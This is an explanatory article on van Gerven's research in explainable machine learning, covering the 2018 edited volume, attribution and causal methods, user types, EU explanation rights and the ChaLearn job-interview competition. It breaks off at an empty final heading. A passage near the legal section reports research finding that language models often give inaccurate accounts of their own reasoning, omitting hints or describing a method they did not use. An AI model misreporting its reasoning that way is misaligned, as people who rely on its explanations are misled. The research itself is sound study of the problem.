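# Marcel van Gerven's work on explainable and interpretable machine learning

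## Van Gerven and the 2018 book on explainable models

Marcel van Gerven is professor of artificial intelligence at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. He works on artificial neural networks and computational models of the brain. Part of that work is in explainable and interpretable machine learning, the study of how people can understand why a trained model gives its outputs. According to Radboud University's *Prof. M.A.J. van Gerven (Marcel)*, he heads the Artificial Cognitive Systems lab at the Donders Institute for Brain, Cognition and Behaviour. He also directs the Nijmegen unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI research groups, and a laboratory on AI for semiconductor manufacturing. According to Radboud University's *Artificial Cognitive Systems*, the lab combines computational modelling with experiments that record people's brain activity and behaviour during difficult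 cognitive tasks. Nearly all of van Gerven's publications on explanation have several authors.

Van Gerven was one of seven editors of *Explainable and Interpretable Models in Computer Vision and Machine Learning* (2018). The book is a good introduction to the field's vocabulary and several of its disputes, though readers need to know a few concepts first.

### A steering network as an example

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built a controller that steers a car using video from a camera behind the windscreen. The controller is a deep neural network, a model made of many layers of simple connected units. A training algorithm learns the strengths of the connections (weights) from video recorded in human-driven cars and the drivers' steering. It compares the network's output with what the driver did and adjusts the weights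 to reduce the difference, without anyone writing rules about lane markings.

An engineer can inspect every weight in such a network and still not know why the car turned left, because no single weight obviously represents a kerb or a parked van. People call the network a black box because they can observe its outputs but cannot tell from its workings why it produced them.

One response is post-hoc explanation, which leaves the trained network unchanged and derives an explanation from it afterwards. An example is a heat map that scores how much each pixel contributed to the steering angle, a kind of scoring called attribution. The other response is to build a model that people can follow from the start. For example, a network could estimate the curvature of the lane and the distance to the car ahead, and a simple controller could turn those quantities into a steering command. Kim and Canny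 discuss an earlier system with this design and put its loss of control accuracy at 40% or more. They also object that the quantities its designers chose were a limited and ad hoc vocabulary for explanations.

If that loss were typical, it would be easy to argue for post-hoc methods. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects them for decisions with serious consequences, such as those in healthcare and criminal justice. Rudin argues that explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that the way forward is to design inherently interpretable models. Much of the disagreement is about how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model, and results from one driving system cannot establish that for medicine or the courts.

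Researchers use "explainable" and "interpretable" inconsistently, so neither term reliably indicates how a method works. The editorial *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data mining* links "explainable" AI mainly with post-hoc methods for black boxes and "interpretable" machine learning with white-box models, whose workings can be inspected. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), instead treats transparency and post-hoc explanation as two competing notions of interpretability, and questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), use "interpretability" broadly to mean the ability to explain a system in terms people can understand, which covers both approaches.

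### The volume and its editors

Springer published the electronic edition on 29 November 2018 and the hardcover in January 2019, in the Springer Series on Challenges in Machine Learning. The editors were Hugo Jair Escalante of INAOE in Mexico, Sergio Escalera of the University of Barcelona, Isabelle Guyon of INRIA and Université Paris-Sud, Xavier Baró of the Open University of Catalonia, and three researchers from Radboud: Yağmur Güçlütürk, Umut Güçlü and van Gerven.

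According to the book's description, vision models had reached almost human-like performance but remained hard to explain. The description poses two questions: "what is the rationale behind the decision made?" and "what in the model structure explains its functioning?" The stated purpose of answering them well is to allow learning machines to be used in decision support systems under human supervision.

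The book has eleven chapters in four parts. The first part, on concepts, has a chapter by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim on evaluation and one by Gabriëlle Ras, van Gerven and Pim Haselager on what different users need from explanations. The part on machine learning covers causal models, interpretable rules for assigning several labels at once, and the effect of network structure on explanations. The part on computer vision covers verbal rationales, combinations of visual explanations, and driving. The last part, on first impressions, has two chapters about screening job candidates and one about interpreting events in video. This part fills more than a third of the book's 299 pages.

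That allocation is evidence of what the seven editors thought important, but only weak evidence of what any of them believed. The contributors are responsible for their own chapters, and their approaches differ. Some explain a finished black box, some alter the network, and the chapter on rules uses a different kind of model. Van Gerven co-wrote only the chapter with Ras and Haselager, and helping to edit the other ten does not mean he shares the opinions in them.

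### How to judge an explanation

The opening chapter by Doshi-Velez and Kim covers much the same ground as their 2017 paper, where they complained that work on interpretability largely relied on a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". A researcher would declare some class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and then look for the most accurate model in that class. This leaves obvious questions open, such as whether a model that uses few features is easier for a person to understand than one that uses few typical examples.

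They do not think every system needs explaining. Software that sorts letters by postal code doesn't, either because its errors have no significant consequences or because people have come to trust it through long use. They argue that the need for explanation arises from incompleteness, when something that matters is missing from the formal statement of the problem. They distinguish this from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the error and calculate with it. They can't do this for a steering network, because nobody can list all the road scenes in which it might fail, and "match the human driver's angle" leaves out part of what people mean by driving safely. An explanation is one way to make such a gap visible.

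Their proposal for testing explanations has three levels, which the steering network can illustrate.

- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses real people on the real task. Safety engineers might search for faults with and without the heat maps, and the experimenter would count the faults they find. An important baseline is how much an explanation from another human would have helped.
- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses simpler tasks, often with lay people. Given a scene and an explanation, can a participant predict which way the network will steer? Can the participant name a change to the scene that would make it steer differently?
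- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** involves no people. The researcher measures a stand-in for quality, such as how few regions a heat map highlights.

The last level, which uses a stand-in for human judgement, costs little, but its value depends on evidence that the stand-in tracks human understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept it chiefly for classes of model already validated in experiments with people, and for methods still too immature for such experiments. Their main advice to researchers is to match the evaluation to the claim. They leave open the question of which stand-ins predict success in which applications. To answer it, they suggest building a large table of each method's measured performance on each task, but concede that this would be expensive because every cell requires an evaluation in a real application. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI in human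 decision-making, still uses the three levels to organise its account of evaluation.

### Heat maps and sentences

The driving chapter by Jinkyu Kim and John Canny deals with a specific way in which a heat map can mislead. In the 2017 paper behind it, the network divides each video frame into a grid of 200 locations and computes a score $a_i$ for each. It then converts the scores into attention weights that sum to one:

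$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j)}$$

The network multiplies the features at location $i$ by $\alpha_i$ before it computes the steering, so a location with a weight near zero can hardly affect the result. The weights form a heat map when plotted over the frame. A location with a high weight may also make no difference, because the later layers can discard its features. Trees and bushes often get high weights only because they stand where road signs tend to be.

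Kim and Canny therefore added a test. They grouped the highlighted points into regions, blacked out one region at a time in the input image, and measured how much the steering prediction got worse. They then removed the regions that had no effect from the map. This eliminated 62% of the highlighted regions on a public dataset from the company Comma.ai and 58% on a dataset from a Hyundai research centre.

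The attention mechanism itself barely reduced accuracy. On the Comma.ai test data, the average steering error was 2.54 degrees for the plain network and between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees for the versions with attention. On a third dataset, the plain network was more accurate by less than a tenth of a degree.

The masking test also has limits. If the left and right lane markings carry the same information, hiding either one alone may change nothing, and the procedure would discard both. Black patches are also unusual on roads, so some of the measured effect may come from the patch itself rather than from what it covers. Kim and Canny want their maps to serve passengers, insurers and police, but they did not test them on any of these groups in the 2017 paper. Counting regions before and after filtering is a functionally-grounded evaluation. It supports the claim that the maps became simpler and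 closer to the network's behaviour, but it does not measure whether passengers understand the car better.

A heat map also leaves the viewer to work out what about a region mattered. The chapter by Zeynep Akata, Lisa Anne Hendricks, Stephan Alaniz and Trevor Darrell covers explanations in words. It builds on Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), who argued in *Generating Visual Explanations* that a good explanation must be true of the particular image and mention what distinguishes the class. Their example is the Western Grebe, a water bird. "A large bird with a white neck and a black back in the water" describes the photograph but would fit other species, while a field-guide definition identifies the species but may list features that the photograph does not show. To meet both conditions, the model in the chapter predicts a species and generates a sentence, and training rewards whole sentences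 that are specific to the class. On a dataset of bird species, its sentences were more discriminating than those of existing captioning systems.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguish introspection, which reports how the model arrived at its output ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from justification, which reports how the visible evidence fits the output ("because it has red eyes"). They chose justification because it may be more useful to people who know nothing about computer vision. But a justification can describe the bird correctly without reflecting how the network classified it. For example, the bird's eyes may be red even though the classifier responded mostly to the water. Such a justification lacks fidelity, the usual term for agreement with what the network computes, and does not help a user who wants to know whether the classifier will fail on a grebe standing on land.

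### What the structure of a network does to its explanations

The work above takes the network as given and looks for a better explanation of it. In *Structuring Neural Networks for More Explainable Predictions*, Rieger, Chormai and colleagues found that a highly accurate network does not automatically yield good explanations. They the propose what they call a middle ground, which keeps the powerful network but modifies its structure slightly so that post-hoc methods work better on it.

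They compared three such methods. The simplest, sensitivity analysis, scores each input $x_i$ by the squared slope of the output $f$:

$$R_i = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

These scores show where a small change to the image would alter the output most, not why the output is high. Guided backpropagation is a variant that drops negative signals on the way back through the layers. Deep Taylor decomposition instead passes the output value itself backwards, layer by layer, and is designed so that the pixel scores add up to $f$.

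One experiment used small pictures of clothing. Flared trousers look a little like a dress, but one would expect the heat map for "trousers" to centre on the gap between the legs and the one for "dress" on the flared outline. In an ordinary network the two maps were almost identical. The authors hypothesized that all classes share one prominent set of features, and that the network separates them through small differences in it. So they reserved units in the last layers for particular classes and added a training penalty on connections between units of different classes. With the penalty, the maps from guided backpropagation and deep Taylor decomposition differed roughly as expected, while those from sensitivity analysis did not change significantly. The penalty did not reduce accuracy, which rose from 83.0% to 84.2% on a standard set of colour photographs. Forbidding the cross-class connections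 outright cut accuracy on the same photographs to 71.8%.

The score behind this comparison rises whenever two maps differ, whether or not either is right. A second experiment is more convincing because the experimenters knew where the evidence was. They placed three pictures side by side, two of them from the same class, and had a recurrent network, which processes its input in sequence, scan the strip from left to right and identify the majority class. A good heat map should highlight the two matching pictures. Two of the network designs had nearly the same accuracy on clothing, 90.0% and 89.8%, but their deep Taylor maps differed greatly in quality. The simpler design's maps were concentrated on the rightmost pixels, the last ones the network had processed. Someone who chose a network on accuracy alone could easily end up with the simpler design.

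### Causes in the model and causes in the world

When Kim and Canny call a region causal, they mean that it changes the network's output. Goudet, Kalainathan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Functional Causal Models with Generative Neural Networks*, the preprint of the chapter with the same title, are after causes among the things that the data describe. Guyon, one of the book's editors, is among its authors. They begin with a case small enough to check by hand. Let $X$ and two noise terms be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let

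$$Y = 0.5X + E_Y, \qquad Z = Y + E_Z.$$

Here $X$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $Z$. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from the other two is nevertheless

$$\hat{Y} = 0.25X + 0.5Z.$$

$Z$ gets the larger coefficient because it contains information about $E_Y$, which $X$ does not. This is fine for predicting $Y$ but misleading as a guide to action, since forcing $Z$ up by one unit would not change $Y$. The same problem applies to every attribution method in the book, because a perfectly faithful explanation of this model would identify $Z$ as the main factor even though $Z$ does not cause $Y$.

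Their remedy is a causal generative neural network. For each variable, a small network computes a value from that variable's supposed causes plus random noise. Together the networks generate artificial data, and training minimizes a statistical distance between the artificial and real samples. To decide between "$X$ causes $Y$" and "$Y$ causes $X$", the researchers fit both models and keep the one whose output is closer to the real data. A user can then fix a variable at a chosen value, cut its links to its own causes, and compute the effects on the other variables.

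The choice of direction depends on an assumption about simplicity, as one of their tests shows. With 2 hidden units per small network, the true direction scored 32.0 and the false one 43.9 (lower is better). With 100 hidden units, the scores were nearly equal, at 24.9 and 24.4. A flexible enough network can imitate the data in either direction, so the method works only when the networks are too limited to do that.

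Goudet and colleagues tested the algorithms on artificial systems of 20 variables. They gave every algorithm the correct list of which variables are directly linked, so the algorithms had to find only the directions of the links. In the one graph they display, their method got 42 links right and 3 wrong. When they corrupted a fifth of the links in the list, all the algorithms did worse, and a rival method that prunes false links came closer to the true graph by one of the measures. In the main experiments, they also assume that no hidden factor influences two of the variables at once, a condition they relax in a later extension. Analysts working with real observational data usually don't have the correct list of links and can't be sure that there are no hidden common causes.

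## What explanation methods can tell different users

In their book chapter *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) ask who needs explanations of a deep neural network and what they can learn from existing methods. Ras and van Gerven revised the chapter's classification of methods in a longer survey in 2022.

### Six users of a self-driving car

The chapter divides users into experts, who build or modify the network, and lay users, who don't need to know how it is built. It uses the example of a self-driving car to illustrate two kinds of expert and four kinds of lay user.

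| User | Role in the example | What they want explained |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer (expert) | Designs a network that locates and classifies objects in video | How design choices affect performance, and where the faults are |
| Developer (expert) | Combines the network with other components into a system that plans the car's actions | How the network behaves in the situations the application must handle |
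| Owner (lay) | Acquires the planning system and produces a car with it | What justifies a prediction, and how far the network is to blame for a malfunction |
| End user (lay) | Buys the car and travels in it | What justifies a prediction, and why the car does not do what the advertising promised |
| Data subject (lay) | Walks past the car, or has a house or vehicle that its cameras record | The ethical side of decisions that follow from the output |
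| Stakeholder (lay) | Makes laws about self-driving cars, or insures them | Ethical and legal questions about any stage of the process |

One person can have several of these roles. "Lay" refers only to knowledge of the network, so a car manufacturer that buys its planning system from a supplier counts as a lay user. Pedestrians are probably the hardest to serve, because they never see the dashboard and, unlike buyers, have no contract with anyone and no seller to demand answers from.

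Ras and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure that lead people to ask for explanations. A network dysfunctions when it fails to work as intended, for example because of a bug. It misfunctions when it has side effects that people find unacceptable. A car that does not detect a cyclist dysfunctions, while one that detects cyclists but routinely passes too close to them might be misfunctioning. Experts mostly need information about the system's basic processes to find and repair faults. Lay users more often want to know how a particular outcome came about, to judge whether it conflicts with values such as fairness. On this account, users understand an outcome when they grasp how the network reached it, even if they disagree with it.

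### The 2018 classification

Van Gerven and his coauthors judge explanation methods by five properties. They say fidelity to what the network computes is arguably the most important. An explanation has clarity if it is unambiguous and parsimony if it is simple, though how simple it should be depends partly on the user. Generalizability is the range of network designs that a method can handle. Explanatory power is the number of kinds of question a method can answer.

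Rule extraction produces rules that approximate the network's decisions. Researchers can feed the network many inputs, record the outputs, and fit rules to the pairs, which works on any model. They can also derive rules for each layer and merge them, but this ties the method to a particular network design. Ras and colleagues rate rules highest for clarity, because people can read them like a formal language. Parsimony depends on the number of rules, and nobody has a formal measure of how many are too many for a given reader. Rules that cover one input and its close neighbours are more faithful to the network than rules that cover every possible input. A regulator who wants to know how the car behaves in general would therefore get a less reliable answer than a passenger who asks about one braking manoeuvre.

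Attribution methods change the input or some internal component and record how much the output changes. They can show which part of a scene mattered, but not why. They are also less clear than rules, since even two engineers can interpret the same heat map differently. Their fidelity is uncertain too. The chapter cites experiments by Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues in which attribution scores responded to factors that had no effect on the prediction.

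Intrinsic methods, such as the class-specific units of Rieger, Chormai and colleagues, change the network's design or training to make its internal workings easier to interpret. In the 2018 account, they explain nothing by themselves, but they increase the fidelity, clarity and parsimony of attribution. All these ratings come from reading the literature, not from experiments comparing the classes.

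### What was missing in 2018

Ras and colleagues concluded that methods could show how aspects of the input influenced the output, but that people could interpret the results only if they knew how networks operate. They knew of no explanation methods for lay users. Ideally, such a method would use simple language to answer questions about every operation of the application. They thought this would be difficult because people can ask so many different questions.

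The claim that nothing existed for lay users was a little too strong. The bird classifier of Hendricks, Akata and colleagues already generated explanations in plain sentences, though these covered only why a bird belonged to a species.

The authors also named two concerns that explanation methods cannot resolve on their own. The first is bias in the data. The people who label training images may be prejudiced, and video from one place may be a poor guide to roads elsewhere. Attribution can reveal which features a network has learned, but someone must use other methods to find out whether those features amount to bias. The second concern is unfair outcomes. A network's computations don't show whether an organisation has used it responsibly, so the authors look to laws and regulations. Their example of opaque data use is SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting fraud. A court in The Hague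 stopped it in 2020 because the legislation behind it violated the right to private life.

### The 2022 field guide

Ras, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Deep Learning*, wrote a field guide for newcomers, with van Gerven and Derek Doran as the other authors. It compares methods from the point of view of the 2018 chapter's expert users and sorts them into three new classes:

- Visualization methods highlight the characteristics of an input that strongly influence the output. The class largely corresponds to attribution.
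- Model distillation trains a separate, simpler model to mimic the network. It includes rule extraction, but the simpler model can also be a decision tree, a graph or a formula that holds only near one input. LIME, a popular method of the last kind, varies one input many times, records the network's outputs, and fits a simple model to them.
- Intrinsic methods now include networks that produce an explanation along with each output.

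The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. For example, a 2010 method by David Baehrens and colleagues counts as attribution in the chapter and as distillation in the guide.

Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanation applies most directly to distillation. She argues that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because a simple model that always agreed with the black box could replace it. The guide includes a result from Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton, who trained decision trees on a network's predictions. These trees performed better than trees trained directly on the data, but worse than the network. A user therefore has to choose between keeping the network, with an explanation that is sometimes wrong about it, and switching to the tree, which makes more errors.

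Ras and colleagues partly concede Rudin's point. In an early "word of caution", they cite Rudin and advise readers to consider whether other algorithms could do the job. Their example of misuse is facial recognition in US federal law enforcement, which agencies adopted although it was significantly less accurate for people who were not white or not male. But they think deep networks have benefited medicine, and unlike Rudin, they do not reject black-box models accompanied by explanations for all high-stakes decisions.

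The two positions overlap more than this suggests. The guide's intrinsic methods include image classifiers, introduced in papers Rudin co-wrote, that classify a picture by its similarity to learned prototypes. The network computes its answer from these similarities, so no second model is needed to approximate its reasoning. But a reader can follow that reasoning only in part, because the network measures similarity using features it learned itself.

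The guide leaves "explanation" undefined because it considers defining the term a philosophical activity outside its goal. Its working description is any information that helps a user understand and communicate why a model decides as it does. Philosophers object that the field is reinventing accounts of explanation that already exist. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, made a similar complaint in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 review of research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He found that most work on explainable AI relied on the researchers' intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

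According to that older literature, people usually ask contrastive questions, meaning why one thing happened rather than another. A heat map for "pedestrian" does not show a developer why the network output that label rather than "cyclist". Ras and colleagues mention contrastive explanations and counterfactual ones, which describe what would have changed the result, but their guide does not give either its own class.

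A loose description does little harm when sorting methods, but it is more of a problem when judging whether an explanation is good. The guide's introduction lists four features of a rationale that people trust: it is easy to interpret, relatable to the user, connected with context or the user's experience, and reflective of the user's own thinking. A false explanation could have all four. The guide calls for fidelity elsewhere, but its working description does not require it.

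### Training a network to explain itself

The same gap appears in joint training, an intrinsic method that adds an explanation task to the network's main task. In the general form that Ras and colleagues give, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\alpha\,L(y_n, y'_n) + \beta\,L(e_n, e'_n)\Big].$$

In the $n$th of $N$ training examples, $y_n$ is the correct answer, $y'_n$ is the network's prediction, $e_n$ is the explanation supplied with the data, and $e'_n$ is the explanation the network generates. $L$ measures the error, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between good predictions and good explanations.

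This formula does not ensure that explanations are faithful, although the guide argues that an intrinsic network can learn explanations that are optimal by some standard of fidelity. It rewards a generated explanation for resembling the supplied one, which is often a sentence that a person wrote, and neither term compares the explanation with how the network reached its prediction. A network could therefore do very well on both terms with explanations unrelated to its decisions. The guide does report that generated explanations are sometimes inconsistent, and that suitable training data are difficult and slow to obtain.

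Some designs connect the explanation to the prediction. Tao Lei and colleagues built a sentiment-analysis network in which one part selects a small set of words from a text and another predicts the text's sentiment from those words. The user knows that the prediction came from the selected words, but not why the network selected them.

### Testing explanations

Nobody knows the correct explanation for most network outputs, so researchers have to test explanations indirectly. The guide's evidence comes mostly from 2016 to 2021, and the networks studied were far smaller than today's leading models.

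A simple way to test a heat map is to replace the highlighted regions with random pixels and measure how far the classification score changes. As with Kim and Canny's black patches, the score may fall merely because the picture looks strange. Sara Hooker and colleagues designed remove-and-retrain to address this. They computed a heat map for every training and test image, replaced a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels with the image's average colour, and trained new networks on the altered images. If accuracy still falls, the missing pixels must have carried useful information. Several widely used methods were no better than random choice at finding such pixels. However, the test measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which is not quite the same as what the original network used.

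Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed an even more basic check, parameter randomization, which compares heat maps from a trained network with maps from a network whose weights are random. If the maps look alike, the method cannot reveal much about what the network learned. Simple gradient maps passed, but maps from guided backpropagation, one of the methods that Rieger and colleagues used, hardly changed when the researchers randomized the later layers. A method can pass this check and still be misleading, so the check is most useful for ruling methods out.

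Attention weights caused a longer dispute. Many researchers assumed that a language model's attention weights showed which words mattered to its output. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested this in 2019 and found only a weak correlation between attention weights and other measures of a word's importance. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith altered the weights in trained models and found that words with higher weights sometimes, but not always, had more influence on the prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had not disproved that attention could serve as an explanation. Shikhar Vashishth and colleagues found that whether the weights were interpretable depended on the task, and that they were not interpretable when the input was a single sequence. The weak correlation is hard to interpret because either the attention weights or the other measures could be wrong,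 and remove-and-retrain gives reason to doubt many of those other measures.

Few experiments involved people. In one by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, LIME helped participants predict a model's output on tabular data, but their ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. Sérgio Jesus and colleagues (2021) had fraud analysts make decisions with and without explanations from LIME and similar methods. According to Ras and colleagues, the analysts were significantly faster with explanations but slightly less accurate than with the basic data alone, though the difference in accuracy was not significant. Faster decisions are valuable if accuracy holds up, but they could also mean that the analysts were checking less carefully.

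Large language models now offer something close to the interface hoped for in the 2018 chapter. They will answer almost any question about their own output in plain language, but their answers are not always faithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also from 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when they asked how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. Newer models have replaced all three, so the percentages may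 not hold for current systems.

### The legal right to an explanation

In their 2018 chapter, Ras and colleagues based the demand for explanations partly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation uses their personal data in automated decisions, and requires clear and plain language. Ras and colleagues treated this as a demand to explain the outcomes of networks, but a year earlier Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi had argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of individual decisions.

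The Court of Justice of the European Union largely took the chapter's position in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received, including a score, indicated very good credit standing. In the chapter's terms, the explanation lacked fidelity because it did not match the assessment.

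The judges held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. This comes close to requiring fidelity, clarity and parsimony, and publishing a network's weights would clearly not comply. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which would be a counterfactual explanation. A company that considers some of the information a trade secret must submit that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

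The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of a system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a European Commission page, people can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as employment and education. It does not cover self-driving cars, so it would not help the pedestrian in the chapter's example. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

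Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the AI Act took effect. But the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, delayed the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk. Those rules will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The right depends on that classification, so people will probably be unable to rely on it before then.

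## Experiments on networks that judge people and video

Van Gerven has also worked on explaining particular networks, most of which judge people from short videos. The largest of these projects was a 2017 competition run by ChaLearn, an organisation that sets machine-learning challenges. Entrants had to predict whether viewers would invite a person to a job interview, and then explain the prediction. *Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018) describes the competition's design and results. Its 17 authors include all seven editors of the 2018 book.

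### The ChaLearn competition

The data were 10,000 clips of about 15 seconds each, taken from more than 3,000 YouTube videos of people speaking English to a camera. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated the people in them by comparing two clips at a time. They chose which person seemed friendlier, more authentic, more organised, more comfortable and more imaginative, and which one to invite for a job interview. The adjectives stood for the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (reversed) and openness.

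The organisers used 321,684 of these pairs to compute scores between 0 and 1. Their method, a Bradley-Terry-Luce model, gives each clip a strength $s$ on each trait and assumes that a worker picks clip $i$ over clip $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}.$$

Comparisons avoid the problem that some people give higher marks than others. But only one worker saw each pair, so the data could not show whether people agreed. The organisers showed 100 pairs to 12 new participants and measured the spread of their answers, where 0 means that everyone agreed and 1 is the maximum spread. The average was 0.72 for "organised" and 0.85 for "imaginative", so participants agreed more than they would by chance but were far from a consensus.

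The five trait scores account for 91% of the variance in the interview scores, so the interview label adds little to the trait labels. Workers answered all six questions on one screen, so a worker who liked one speaker may have picked that person for every question.

In the first stage, teams predicted the interview scores of unseen clips. The published results fit the formula

$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|t_i - p_i|,$$

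where $t_i$ is the crowd's score for clip $i$ and $p_i$ is the prediction. (The paper's own formula also divides by the summed error from always guessing the average. With about 2,000 test clips, that would give such a guess a score of almost exactly 1, but the paper reports 0.8817 for it.)

The winning team scored 0.9209 out of a possible 1. Most clips have scores near the average, so the winners' error was only about a third lower than that of guessing the average every time. Escalante and colleagues also tried the easier task of predicting whether a clip was above or below average. The winning approach was right 77.1% of the time, against roughly 50% for random guessing. Of the four valid entries, only the winner beat the organisers' own network, and one did worse than guessing the average.

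### Two explanations of a hiring recommendation

In the second stage, teams had to explain their recommendations in text. Although 72 participants registered, only two teams finished. A jury of experts in psychology, recruitment and computer science marked a sample of their explanations out of 5.

Heysem Kaya, Furkan Gürpınar and Albert Ali Salah built the system that won the first stage. Kaya and Salah also wrote the 2018 book's chapter on explaining job interview decisions. Their system extracts features from the face, voice and scene, and a random forest (a large set of decision trees) uses them to predict the traits and the interview score. To produce explanations, the team labelled each predicted trait as high or low and trained a single decision tree to turn the five labels into "invite" or "do not invite". The written explanation follows the path through the tree. For example, one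 woman was not invited "due to her low apparent agreeableness and extraversion impressions".

The text comes from the single tree, a second, simpler model, so it does not explain the interview score that won the first stage. It also gives little detail about where the trait ratings came from. The woman would learn that the system rated her disagreeable mainly because of her facial features, but not which features. The ranking of the traits also depends on the model. The tree puts agreeableness first, while an earlier linear regression on the crowd's labels gave conscientiousness the most weight.

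Achmadnoer Sukma Wicaksana and Cynthia Liem of Delft University of Technology used only features that they could describe in words, such as how often a speaker raised their inner eyebrows, how much the face moved, and how complex the transcript was. They combined these features with simple linear models. In one report, the speaker had used 47 words, which put them at the 62nd percentile, and a higher count typically raised the score. A recruiter can trace such a prediction back to its features, but this is hardly worth doing because the predictions were little better than guessing the average. The system scored 0.8877 for the interview label, and its error was only about 5% smaller than that of guessing. The Delft system also ignored the sound of the voice and the scene, so this result does not show how much interpretability reduces accuracy in general.

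| Criterion | Kaya, Gürpınar and Salah | Wicaksana and Liem |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the text | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Relevance to the decision | 3.58 | 3.23 |
| Scientific soundness | 3.40 | 3.43 |
| Help in understanding the model | 3.83 | 2.40 |
| Creativity | 2.67 | 3.40 |

The two teams shared first place. None of the criteria measured fidelity. The jurors judged whether an explanation seemed to help them understand the model, but nobody tested whether they could use it to predict the model's output, as Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded evaluation would require.

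### Hiding parts of the input

Güçlütürk, Güçlü and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Apparent Personality Analysis with Deep Residual Networks*, studied a deep network that predicts the five traits from pictures and sound. Van Gerven was one of the authors. The network had come third in an earlier ChaLearn contest, with 0.9109 against the winner's 0.9129. To explain it they used occlusion, an attribution method that hides part of the input and measures how much the output changes:

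1. Run the network on the first frame of a clip, with the full soundtrack, and record the five trait scores $p_1,\dots,p_5$.
2. Cover a square of 10 by 10 pixels with grey, keep the soundtrack the same, and run the network again to get new scores $p'_1,\dots,p'_5$.
3. Compute the distance between the two sets of scores:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{5}(p_k - p'_k)^2}$$

4. Move the square by four pixels and repeat until the squares have covered the whole frame. Then plot the distances over the frame as a heat map.

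Suppose, using invented numbers, that covering an eye lowers agreeableness from 0.55 to 0.52, raises openness from 0.60 to 0.64, and does not change the other traits. The distance is $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.04^2}=0.05$. If covering part of a bookshelf changes only one trait, by 0.01, the distance is 0.01. The eye therefore looks five times as important on the map, but the map does not show that one trait fell and the other rose.

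In the real maps, faces influenced the predictions most, though the part of the face that mattered varied greatly between frames. Background objects sometimes influenced the predictions too, but less than faces did.

A second experiment recorded whether each change raised or lowered the predicted scores. A separate network divided the frames into background, hair, skin, eyes, nose and mouth, and the researchers covered one region at a time across all the test clips. Covering the background raised predicted extraversion and lowered conscientiousness, while covering the mouth raised openness. They reported each effect as a $t$-value, which depends on both the size and the consistency of the change, so with about 2,000 test clips a tiny change can be statistically significant.

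They did the same with sound by filtering out narrow bands of frequencies. Predictions of extraversion and openness responded only to the lower bands, while predictions of the other traits responded to both low and high bands. Güçlütürk and colleagues suggest that vowels mattered more than consonants for predicting extraversion and openness.

Part of the effect may come from the mask itself, as with Kim and Canny's black patches. Even a reliable result shows only that the nose region changed the prediction, not which feature of the nose did.

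### Does the background matter?

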